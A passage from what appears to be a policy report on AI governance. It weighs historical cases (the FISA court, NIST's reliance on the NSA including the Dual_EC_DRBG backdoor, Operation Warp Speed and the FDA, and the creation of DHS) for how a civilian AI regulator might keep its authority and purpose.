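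It is also unclear whether the emergency justified the bypass. Hayden believed the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the programme had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that most of its leads had no connection to terrorism. Officials could not have known this in October 2001, but they had years to find out before 2007.

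### How an AI regulator would differ

The FISA court approves or refuses requests from the government, whereas an AI regulator would give orders to companies. The NSA was always going to do the wiretapping, and the court was not competing for that role. The case therefore shows how a president treated a legal limit on a security agency, but it is weaker evidence of whether he would put a civilian agency in charge over a military one.

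A president could bypass an AI regulator by having the Pentagon ask a company for a model that the regulator had told it to hold back. The company's lawyers could challenge the request in court, but a company that wanted government contracts might be as cooperative as the telephone companies were under Bush. They helped with his surveillance programme for years, relying partly on the attorney general's signature, and Congress later protected them from lawsuits over it.

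Whether an order could be kept secret would also depend on what the president wanted done. Nobody could hide an order to take a popular model offline. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers found out about such an order within hours. An intelligence agency's use of an unreleased model would be about as easy to hide as a wiretap. The FISA court had no investigators and found out about the programme because Baker noticed some odd wording. A regulator with the power to inspect companies' computers and records would be more likely to discover such use itself, provided that the White House could not decide which of the regulator's staff were allowed to know about it.

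## Relying on another agency's expertise: NIST, the NSA and encryption standards

A president has less need to bypass a civilian agency that already relies on a security agency's technical judgment. Since 1988 NIST has had legal authority over encryption standards for unclassified federal computers, but it has always had far less expertise in encryption than the NSA. In 2006 it issued a standard containing an NSA algorithm that very probably let the NSA read messages the algorithm was supposed to help protect.

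Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An encryption standard is an agreed method for doing this, which lets products from different companies work together. Normally the method is public and only the key is secret. NIST's standards officially cover federal agencies, but companies that sell to the government build them into their ordinary products, so banks, phone users and foreign governments rely on them too.

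The NSA protects American secrets, which gives it a reason to want strong encryption standards. It also reads foreign communications, so it benefits from any weakness in those standards that nobody else has noticed.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, wanted a standard cipher for government and business. It chose a design based on Lucifer, an IBM cipher, consulted the NSA about it, and published the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, is the fullest account of the NSA's part in this and later standards. Outside experts each wrote a separate assessment for it.

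DES had a much shorter key than Lucifer, 56 bits instead of 128. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so removing one halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try every DES key in about nine days. The same machine would have needed far longer for the other key lengths that American officials considered or adopted:

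| Key length | Where it appears | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | DES | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | An earlier proposal for DES | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip of 1993 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 400,000 years |
| 128 bits | Lucifer, and the shortest key in today's standard | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

The reviewers disagreed about whether the short key had an innocent explanation. Steven Lipner of Microsoft pointed out that it made DES easier to build with the chips of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical reason for going from 64 bits to 56, which the NSA had advocated. NIST had no written record of why it agreed to the cut. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, started from NIST's later judgment that 80 bits were no longer enough by 2013. He calculated that if computing power doubles every 18 months, 56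 bits stopped being enough in about 1977, the year DES came out.

The NSA was also involved in changing the substitution tables, or S-boxes, which replace short strings of bits with other strings to hide patterns in the message. Nobody explained the changes, and many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter the scrambled version. The new tables resisted it. According to Lipner, the original tables would have made Lucifer weaker than DES against anyone who knew the technique, even though Lucifer had a longer key. An IBM designer later said that IBM had also known about the technique and had kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA.

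The NSA's influence made DES weaker in one respect and stronger in another, and outsiders needed more than a decade to work out that the tables were sound. A civilian agency that relies on such advice can't easily accept only the good parts, because it lacks the knowledge to identify them.

### The 1987 law and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of information systems across the government, including civilian ones. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection of documents from the privacy group EPIC, includes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and that the directive had removed the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, from this work.

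With the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), Congress took back responsibility for standards protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers and gave it to the Bureau, which was to draw on the NSA's advice where appropriate. The commerce secretary could make the standards binding. Only the president could overrule them, and he then had to notify Congress. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that the law removed control of such decisions from the military, and that an information-industry association called it "a tremendous step forward".

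In 1989 NIST signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA that gave back much of this control. It set up a working group of six people, three from each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the two agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. Neither agency could act on the issue until it was resolved. The NSA could therefore delay a civilian standard for months by objecting, without anyone formally overruling NIST.

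Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress, criticised these terms before a House subcommittee that May. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989), he said the NSA seemed to have gained more than the advisory role Congress intended. The memorandum also committed NIST to accept the NSA's security ratings of certain computer systems without checking them, and to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. NIST replied that the working group would review only proposals for new research. Socolar thought even this would let the NSA delay projects NIST considered worthwhile.

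The memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary, and he could have insisted on the powers in the Act. NIST gave up influence Congress had assigned it about a year earlier, which suggests a statute cannot make an agency independent if the agency believes it cannot do the work alone. A revised memorandum in 2010 dropped the 60-day appeal but kept the review before publication.

### The Digital Signature Standard and the Clipper chip

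By the late 1980s companies wanted a standard for public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely. The leading commercial method, RSA, could both sign documents and protect secret keys sent over a network. Against its users' wishes, NIST instead adopted an NSA design, the Digital Signature Standard, that could only sign. Preneel found it hard to see any advantage in this for users. Most companies used RSA anyway.

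The Clipper chip was a more open attempt to help the government read messages. In the early 1990s AT&T was about to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES, but the company switched to a sealed chip containing a classified NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. NIST and another government agency would each hold half of each device's master key, and would combine the halves if a court approved a wiretap. The NSA and the FBI promoted the scheme as a compromise between privacy and law enforcement, and the government let companies export Clipper devices much more freely than DES devices.

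NIST made the Clipper scheme a federal standard in 1994 but left out the algorithm because it was secret. The same year Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could get the strong encryption while defeating the feature that gave the government access. Companies and many members of Congress also opposed the scheme for political reasons, and few people bought the devices. Clipper failed largely because the government announced it, so people knew there was a spare key and could refuse to buy the devices.

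### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. They usually start with a small amount of real randomness and use an algorithm to generate more numbers from it. Anyone who can predict the algorithm's output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such algorithms. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, and supplied two constants for it, called P and Q.

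P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result would take impossibly long. The algorithm keeps a secret number, s. It computes sQ and releases most of the digits of the result as output, then computes sP to get its next secret number.

The danger is that whoever chose the constants could have started with a private number d and set P equal to dQ. That person could then predict the output in three steps:

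1. Collect one block of output, which is sQ with 16 bits missing, and try all 65,536 possibilities for those bits.
2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d × sQ equals s × dQ, which is sP, and this gives the algorithm's next secret number.
3. Use that number to compute all the later output, including any keys made from it.

Nobody without d could do this, so the weakness would be invisible in ordinary testing.

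Members of the banking-industry committee that first worked on the algorithm, including NIST, knew about this possibility in 2005. NIST staff had asked in October 2004 where the constants came from, and learned that the NSA had told people not to talk about it. In 2006 researchers also found that the output was not quite random. Discarding more bits from each block would have fixed this and also left an attacker with too many possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

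NIST let users generate their own constants but discouraged this in its standard, and companies had to include the NSA's constants to get their products certified. After two Microsoft researchers publicised the problem in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted 73 certificates that NIST issued for products containing the algorithm between July 2008 and March 2014 (cr.yp.to blog, 2014).

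In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it removed the algorithm from its draft standard the following April.

No public document proves that the NSA kept the secret number d. Felten thought it highly likely and Ronald Rivest of MIT almost certain, while Lipner saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage in what NIST had shown the reviewers. Whatever the NSA intended, others could also exploit the design. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had secretly replaced the constant Q in some of its equipment, probably so that they could decrypt customers' traffic.

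### Why NIST deferred

According to Felten, NIST had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves when it adopted the algorithm, and its employees were spread across too many projects. They concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood. Rivest described NIST's cryptography team as "just a handful" of people and suggested a first target of about 40. The full committee concluded that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted".

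More staff might not have been enough. Academic and industry researchers had already told NIST about both problems, and people don't need to understand elliptic curves to see the risk in unexplained constants from an intelligence agency. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether the algorithm contained a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one. They had worked with NSA colleagues for years and trusted them. Changing the algorithm was also awkward because the Pentagon was already using it.

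The reviewers mostly described NIST as deferring to the NSA rather than following its orders. NIST had the legal authority to refuse throughout, although Preneel said he could not rule out pressure on its staff without seeing more documents. Bush kept his surveillance program from most of the FISA court in 2001, whereas NIST knew about the possible trapdoor and approved the algorithm anyway.

### Open competitions

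NIST had already used an open competition to choose an encryption standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a replacement for DES. Entrants had to publish their designs and explain their choices. Fifteen entries qualified, and the competing teams and other researchers spent the next two years looking for flaws in them. They broke Deutsche Telekom's entry during the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and then selected Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

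Rivest called AES perhaps the jewel of NIST's standards, and the criticism of Dual_EC_DRBG did little damage to AES's reputation. NIST still consulted the NSA, but hundreds of outsiders could check whatever the NSA told it. Rival teams had a strong incentive to find flaws, and the winning team could explain every constant in its design. The NSA later approved AES for classified information, which is reassuring because a weakness in AES would expose American secrets to anyone who found it. The government's use of an algorithm is not always such good evidence of security, because the Pentagon could safely use Dual_EC_DRBG as long as only the NSA knew the secret number d.

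In 2016 NIST began a similar process for post-quantum encryption, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It accepted 69 proposals and published the first three standards in 2024. In 2022 outside researchers broke two of the candidates, one with a laptop over a weekend and the other in about an hour. Both had survived several years of scrutiny, so open review does find flaws, but it can take years. Not everyone trusts the result. Bernstein, who had entered designs himself, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA.

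These standards became urgent in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might break some existing encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). NIST (2026) issued a separate statement the next day.

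The NSA told the operators of military and classified networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster, and OpenAI and Anthropic said that their discoveries did not affect the new standards. This is evidence for premise 2 and, to some extent, premise 4. When the problem arose, NIST, a civilian agency, had a well-tested solution ready, and the NSA urged people to use it. Five weeks earlier, NIST (2026) had published timelines for federal agencies to make the change. But security and White House officials were much more involved than NIST in deciding what to tell the public.

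### Who can check a claim about an AI model?

VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best AI models by attacking them. He also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the NSA's expertise has given it much of a regulator's influence, although the June order gave it no power to stop a release.

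The claim that only the NSA can do this work seems too strong. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards in June and, like the NSA, found the company's first fixes inadequate. But the NSA is far larger. Tens of thousands of people, including contractors, work at its headquarters compound, and it has its own AI unit, which it now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. ABC News describes CAISI as tiny and reports that the head of NIST is also its acting director.

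These descriptions do not show how many people at each agency can test an AI model, since most NSA employees do other work. There also seem to be no public figures for how many CAISI staff have security clearances. A civilian agency can do classified work. For example, Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* says CISA was helping to build the secret system for deciding which models to scrutinize.

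A civilian regulator would not need as many experts as the NSA, because checking an analysis takes fewer people than producing it. Rivest's target of 40 cryptographers was tiny by the NSA's standards. The regulator could also get outside help more easily than the Bureau could in the 1970s, because AI companies, universities and private evaluators know a great deal about frontier models. The companies have reasons to bias their advice, so the regulator would want several independent sources, as NIST had with AES.

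An AI regulator could not copy the AES competition exactly. Anyone can safely study a cipher, but some findings about AI models have to stay secret. The regulator could still publish its testing methods and invite researchers to find faults in them, while keeping the most dangerous test questions secret. It would have to do this before a crisis, since the AES competition took more than four years.

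Secret intelligence is harder to deal with. NIST could have rejected Dual_EC_DRBG and lost almost nothing, because the same standard contained three other algorithms. But if the NSA warned a regulator that a foreign government was about to misuse a model, and would not show its evidence, rejecting the warning would risk an attack. The regulator would probably accept it, even with excellent staff. Giving some of its experts clearances in advance would help, but only if the White House let them see the evidence, and in 2001 it shut out most of the Justice Department's senior lawyers.

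## Military help under civilian authority: Operation Warp Speed

A civilian agency that lacks people or skills can borrow them temporarily and still make the decisions. Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020, did this on a large scale. Military officials held most of its senior posts, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the civilian regulator of medicines, decided whether the public could use the vaccines.

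An agency that borrows capacity uses another agency's staff, equipment or skills but still decides what to do with them, whereas one that transfers authority lets the other agency decide. If a civilian agency can borrow military capacity without transferring authority, premise 4 could hold even in a crisis where military personnel do much of the work.

### Who ran the programme

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department. The two departments' secretaries co-chaired its board. Under them, Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive at the drug company GSK, was chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, who had managed the Army's logistics, was chief operating officer. Slaoui held about $10 million of GSK stock, and GSK was helping to develop one of the vaccines, but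 federal ethics rules did not apply to him because he worked for an outside contractor.

The health news outlet STAT obtained an organisation chart dated 30 July 2020. Roughly 60 of the 90 leaders on it were military officials, including at least four generals, and many had never worked in health care. The chart exaggerates the military's share of the whole effort, because it omits most of the HHS officials involved, who numbered at least 600 according to HHS. *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that 76 Defense Department officials were assigned to the programme in September 2021, alongside hundreds from HHS.

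The military's role went beyond logistics. A Pentagon appointee directed vaccine development, though HHS officials led the six teams that dealt with individual companies. Three people told STAT that the HHS office responsible for developing emergency medicines played a marginal role, but a company making vials said it took nearly all its questions to that office.

Perna's side of the programme handled supplies, production and distribution. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and officers worked inside the factories to find shortages before they stopped production. Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act helped manufacturers get scarce materials. The HHS secretary decided which groups should get the first doses, and according to Air Force Medicine, Warp Speed staff then calculated how many doses each state would receive.

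The government also paid companies to start large-scale manufacturing before their trials had finished, so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) puts spending commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They had reached at least $29.8 billion by September 2021.

Americans got their first shots on 14 December 2020, seven months after the launch. Vaccines have typically taken ten years or more to develop. Production was slower than officials had hoped. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. By September 2021 the government had acquired 673 million doses, more than enough for every American.

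It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the military. Hall and Packard (2022), who both worked in the programme, argue in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* that only the Defense Department had the planning, logistics and purchasing skills the job required. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, paid for its own research and development, but had a government order for its doses and priority access to supplies.

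### How the Army bought vaccines

Army contracting staff signed agreements with the vaccine companies, often using HHS money. For five of the six companies, they used "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many federal purchasing rules. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) traces the legal language behind these agreements to the creation of NASA in 1958, so officials were again using a power that existed long before the crisis.

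These agreements were faster partly because the two sides could negotiate terms that ordinary contracts fix in advance, such as who owns the resulting inventions. This flexibility attracted companies that normally avoid government work. Senior officials also joined staff meetings and reviewed documents as soon as they arrived, which they said cut months from the usual process. The specialist Pentagon office at first had 10 to 12 employees directly supporting the programme, and they worked long hours. Around May 2021 it got permission to add about 75 people. A small number of experienced buyers can evidently make a large difference, so a civilian agency may not need to borrow or train many.

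The public found the spending harder to trace. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that three departments had put at least $12.5 billion into other transaction agreements for the pandemic by March 2021. Nearly 60% of that went through one company that managed a consortium of contractors. The company passed the money on to members, but the federal purchasing database did not show which members had received it. Agencies also failed to record some of the spending correctly.

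Hall and Packard defend the programme's openness, saying that staff gave unredacted contracts to GAO and congressional committees when asked, and worked with companies to publish lightly redacted versions. Congress could therefore check the deals fairly well, unlike anyone relying on the public database. The secrecy came more from the purchasing method than from military involvement, since HHS, a civilian department, used the same method.

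### The FDA's two-month rule

Most FDA officials were barred from joining Warp Speed because the agency had to judge the vaccines impartially. The main exception, Janet Woodcock, took leave from running the FDA's drug centre to work on treatments. This kept the people trying to get vaccines out quickly mostly separate from those deciding whether the vaccines were good enough.

In the summer of 2020 the FDA told companies that it would not authorise a vaccine for emergency use until at least half the participants in the final trial had been followed for two months after their last dose. The agency chose this period based on when side effects had usually appeared in the past. President Trump had repeatedly promised an authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November, but by September it was clear that the rule made this impossible.

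The best account of what followed is an August 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The Democratic-led subcommittee wrote it in hostile terms, but it draws on emails, text messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, whom Trump had chosen to head the FDA. Hahn sent the formal guidance to HHS and the White House for approval in September. Officials at both objected to the two months. On 23 September Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn that the White House would not sign off, and Trump publicly called the guidance "a political move".

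The FDA bypassed them on 6 October by publishing the two-month standard in an appendix to the briefing papers for an upcoming meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. Hahn warned the White House but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance was approved.

Companies could not legally sell a vaccine without the FDA's permission, but GAO notes that the FDA commissioner grants emergency authorisations under power delegated by the HHS secretary. Alex Azar, then the secretary, could in principle have made the decision himself.

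Several other things made this unattractive. The companies had already planned their trials around the FDA's advice, and in September nine of them publicly pledged to seek authorisation only after a final-stage trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. A president who wanted an early vaccine needed a company willing to apply for authorisation. He also needed the public to take the vaccine, so the FDA's reputation gave the agency power that no statute did. Hahn argued that any change to the guidance would leak and make the public trust the vaccine less.

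Thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every week, so the White House could reasonably ask whether two months was too long to wait for more data. But the officials from Azar's office who questioned the science had no training in vaccines, and the World Health Organization was proposing an even stricter standard.

Meadows pressed Hahn again in December, after Pfizer had applied for authorisation. Press reports said he told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine by the end of 11 December. The FDA authorised it that day, but Hahn had told Meadows the previous evening that the agency had decided to go ahead. The threat may have brought the authorisation forward by some hours, but there is no sign that it changed the outcome.

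The FDA had been less firm about treatments. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine after Trump promoted it on thin evidence, then withdrew the authorisation in June and refused to restore it. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican convention, after Trump accused the agency of stalling. Hahn overstated the benefits at a press conference and later apologised. The FDA had the same legal powers in both cases, and it may have held firm on vaccines partly because so many companies and outside experts were watching.

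None of this pressure came from the generals, as far as the subcommittee's evidence shows. One of the people Hahn had to persuade was Paul Mango, a civilian HHS official who was also one of Warp Speed's senior leaders. As with CAISI in 2026, the threat to the FDA's independence came from its own political superiors. Hahn later suggested considering whether the FDA should be independent of HHS.

### How the CDC lost hospital data

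The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), founded in 1946, is the main federal public health agency. Early in the pandemic, hospitals sent it daily figures on COVID-19 patients and available beds. In July 2020 HHS told them to report to a new HHS database instead, mostly through a private contractor called TeleTracking. Officials said the CDC's system was too slow and incomplete. The complaint had some merit, because the government was using the figures to decide which hospitals should get scarce drugs. Critics feared that political appointees would control the data.

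This transferred authority away from the CDC, even though the agency was old and well known. The work went to its parent department, HHS, and not to the military. The CDC could still use the data, and in December 2022 HHS moved hospital reporting back to a CDC system.

The CDC was easier to bypass than the FDA because HHS needed nothing from it. Hospitals had been reporting to the CDC voluntarily and could start sending their figures elsewhere the next day, whereas a vaccine company needed the FDA's authorisation. Another report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the administration had overruled scientists to weaken several CDC guidance documents, which it could also do without consent from anyone outside the government. In these cases the CDC was effectively a technical body, although it has some legal powers, such as over quarantine. The comparison supports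 premise 4 for a regulator whose approval companies need, and suggests that expertise and a long history are poor substitutes for that power.

### When the military left

The two departments extended their first agreement, which was due to expire on 31 January 2021, to May and then to the end of the year. The Biden administration renamed the programme and, according to GAO's *The Players* (2021), made the HHS secretary responsible for its overall direction. But the new agreement put the Defense Department in charge of carrying out most of the vaccine work, so the military still had a large practical role after the election.

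From October 2021 military staff trained their HHS replacements for about a month, then let them lead while the officers assisted. The partnership dissolved on 31 December, although the Omicron variant was spreading quickly. A new HHS office took over formally, but the work itself moved at different speeds:

| Work | The military's part | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising vaccines | No part in the decision | Stayed with the FDA |
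| Tracking doses | Helped build the software | Went to the CDC |
| Supply and distribution | Led it | Went to HHS on paper, with some military staff remaining |
| Buying vaccines | Army staff negotiated the contracts | The Pentagon agreed to help until at least September 2023 |

GAO doubted that HHS was ready. By 1 December, HHS had not taken over any of the supply and distribution work and was still waiting for contractors to fill the gaps. It had found staff shortages in four areas but had no plan to fix them. HHS rejected GAO's advice on staffing, saying it had completed its staffing assessments, but those assessments did not resolve the shortages.

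HHS borrowed military staff temporarily, though the arrangement ran eleven months past the end date in the first agreement, and almost three years past it for purchasing. The expiry dates helped because officials had to decide each time whether to continue. But HHS had relied on military planners for a year and a half without hiring enough of its own. A civilian AI agency that borrowed staff would need money from the start to train replacements, or nobody would be ready to take over when each agreement expired.

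### What an AI regulator could borrow

The military had no strong competing interest in the vaccines. It ran some COVID-19 research to protect its personnel, but a vaccine that worked for civilians also worked for soldiers. Once doses were being distributed, the Pentagon had little reason to stay involved. The Pentagon wants frontier AI models for its own operations, however, and a decision to delay or restrict a model could deprive it of something useful. Officers on loan to an AI regulator would help judge products that their own service wanted, and the Pentagon might prefer them to stay at the regulator.

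Whether military help weakens civilian authority also depends on the kind of help. The FDA's own scientists judged the trial results, so Perna's staff could run the deliveries without affecting that judgment. An AI regulator would be most tempted to borrow the NSA's model testers, whose findings would largely determine its decisions. NIST kept its legal authority over encryption standards but still approved an algorithm it did not understand. Borrowing secure buildings, computing power or contracting staff would be much safer, provided the regulator employed enough people who could assess models themselves.

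Secrecy would also make it difficult to copy what the FDA did in October 2020, when Hahn published the standard for authorising a vaccine over the White House's objections. He could do this because the standard was not secret, although Warp Speed officials held classified meetings and worried about Chinese and Russian spying. The hacking tests under the June 2026 order are classified, so an official who published their details to win an argument with the White House could go to prison.

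## How civilian agencies acquire security missions

Operation Warp Speed's military officers eventually returned to their own jobs, but a civilian agency can also take on security work permanently. Premise 5, that an AI regulator would keep its civilian purpose, can fail even if the military never gives the regulator orders. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Army's nuclear weapons on its first day, but an AI regulator would be more likely to take on security tasks gradually, each for a sensible reason.

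### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* tries to explain how institutions can change greatly without being abolished. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, Britain's House of Lords was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats. Successive governments cut its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones, and by 2006 it had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

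They distinguish four kinds of change, including displacement and layering. Displacement means replacing old rules with new ones. It can be slow, as in China, where markets took over from state control as more people chose to use them. Layering means adding new rules or tasks without removing the old ones. For example, a government might leave neighbourhood schools alone but offer parents vouchers for other schools, which could slowly undermine the neighbourhood schools and their funding.

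Drift happens when circumstances change but nobody updates the rules. For example, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party avoided giving growing cities more seats in parliament, so rural votes came to count for more. Conversion means using existing rules for new purposes, as when new leaders turned the YMCA from a mainly religious body into a community organisation.

Two conditions help predict which kind of change will occur: whether the institution's defenders can veto changes, and how much discretion its rules give the people who interpret and enforce them.

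| | Rules leave little discretion | Rules leave much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

If defenders of the existing rules can block a repeal, their opponents have to add something alongside them or let events make them less effective. If the defenders are weak, opponents can replace precise rules and reinterpret vague ones.

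Suppose Congress told a regulator to protect the public from dangerous AI models. If the regulator had powerful political allies and a precise statute, anyone who wanted it to do security work would probably have to add a new duty, such as screening models for the Pentagon. If it had few allies and the statute didn't define "dangerous", a new director could decide, without any change to the law, that the most dangerous models were Chinese ones.

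Discretion can also strengthen a civilian mission. In 1964 Congress created a deliberately weak commission to enforce equal opportunity in employment. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring court cases, and judges interpreted the law broadly, which made American affirmative action rules some of the strongest in the world.

### Why Congress merged 22 agencies

In November 2002, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from 22 existing agencies that together had nearly a quarter of a million employees. The agencies included the Customs Service, the Coast Guard, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and a laboratory that studied animal diseases. Many of the 22 did work that had little to do with terrorism.

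President Bush at first opposed creating a Department of Homeland Security, then proposed a much larger one than anyone else had. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress, but more importantly because the merger served domestic goals unrelated to terrorism. It gave the merged agencies new security duties without promising more money, so they had to take resources from older duties such as environmental regulation. A president could weaken regulation this way without attacking it in public.

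Cohen and colleagues support this with three kinds of evidence. First, the White House pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its own aides warned of risks to security. Second, legislators and agency employees understood at the time that the merger threatened older duties. Third, the White House required the merger to add no cost, while considering whether to include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. They say these choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' older work, though they admit that they cannot establish how far officials consciously planned this.

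The evidence about motives is weaker than they suggest. Terrorists had just hijacked four airliners, and many people feared an attack on a nuclear plant, so there were obvious security reasons to consider both agencies. Supporters of the merger also had an innocent explanation for its low budget. *Improving Efficiency and Reducing Costs in the Department*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that combining agencies would remove duplication, and objected to House bill provisions that protected Customs and the Coast Guard from full consolidation. But whatever the president intended, an agency that gets new work without new money has to cut back elsewhere.

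### What happened to the Coast Guard's older work

The Coast Guard was the largest agency in the merger. In the two years before the September 11 attacks, it had spent about 62% of the operating hours of its boats, ships and aircraft on work other than homeland security. Cuéllar (2007), in *Running Aground*, collected figures on what happened to some of that work:

| Coast Guard activity | Before | After |
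|---|---|---|
| Hours protecting fish and other marine life | Level before the attacks | Down by a third by early 2003 |
| Hours enforcing marine safety | Level before the attacks | Down 43% by early 2003 |
| Hours protecting the marine environment | Level before the attacks | Down 64% by early 2003 |
| Yearly spending on environmental protection | Over $250 million in 2001 | Under $150 million in 2005 |
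| Safety and environmental rules issued per year | About 2.6 in 2001–02 | About 2 in 2003–07 |

The first three rows compare the period before the attacks with the year to March 2003, when the Coast Guard joined DHS. The merger therefore cannot have caused most of the fall in hours. The Coast Guard took on new duties within days of the attacks and was soon escorting ships into port. It would presumably have taken on these duties in any department. The number of rules was also falling before the merger, from about 3.8 a year in the later Clinton years.

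Major rules, those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, provide better evidence against the merger. The Coast Guard issued about one major safety or environmental rule a year in the eight years before it joined DHS, including the first two years of the Bush administration, but none in its first four years in the department. If such rules had kept coming at random at the old rate, the chance of four years without one would have been about 2%. The Coast Guard said it postponed rules on oil spills because of its counter-terrorism workload.

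Legislators foresaw that moving the Coast Guard into the Department of Homeland Security could weaken its older duties. A House committee voted against the move, and Congress added protections for those duties to the final law. This is layering, because new duties were added while the old ones remained in law. There was also some drift, since the Coast Guard, which regulated the cruise industry's pollution, wrote fewer rules while the industry grew quickly. Despite the law's protections, the department's secretary could still decide which duties got people and money.

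Across the department, the share of resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006. Because the regular budget was nearly flat, spending on that work fell by roughly three-quarters.

Some of the Coast Guard's older work survived. It rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and its total budget eventually rose. It later reported slightly more hours for some civilian tasks, such as fisheries enforcement, and claimed to be meeting some of its civilian targets. Cuéllar is unconvinced, partly because the Coast Guard judged its protection of marine life by the share of boarded fishing boats that were obeying the rules, so it could report success even if it boarded fewer boats and missed more offenders.

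### FEMA's changes of direction

FEMA had already moved away from security work once. President Carter created it from several smaller agencies, and in the 1980s it put much of its effort into preparing for nuclear war. After the Cold War, a new director, James Lee Witt, shifted its focus to floods, hurricanes and other natural disasters. A security mission can therefore shrink when the threat behind it fades, though in FEMA's case this also took a new director.

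The 2003 merger turned FEMA's focus back to terrorism. According to Cuéllar, the agency's basic budget was already shrinking before Katrina, which made it harder for FEMA to limit the damage. FEMA had also lost some of its protection in Congress. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, attributes a change in congressional influence over FEMA to the new layers of bureaucracy above the agency and the overlapping committees that oversaw them. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the merger weakened the people best placed to veto the neglect of FEMA's older work.

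Congress partly reversed course after FEMA's failures during Hurricane Katrina. A 2006 law kept FEMA as a distinct agency within the Department of Homeland Security and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its responsibilities. Twenty years later, FEMA still had defenders in both parties. *Budget plan would stymie Trump's FEMA cuts* (Frank, 2026) describes a bipartisan spending bill that would require FEMA to maintain its disaster staff. A later bill included $5.7 billion for FEMA and another $26.4 billion for disaster relief, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

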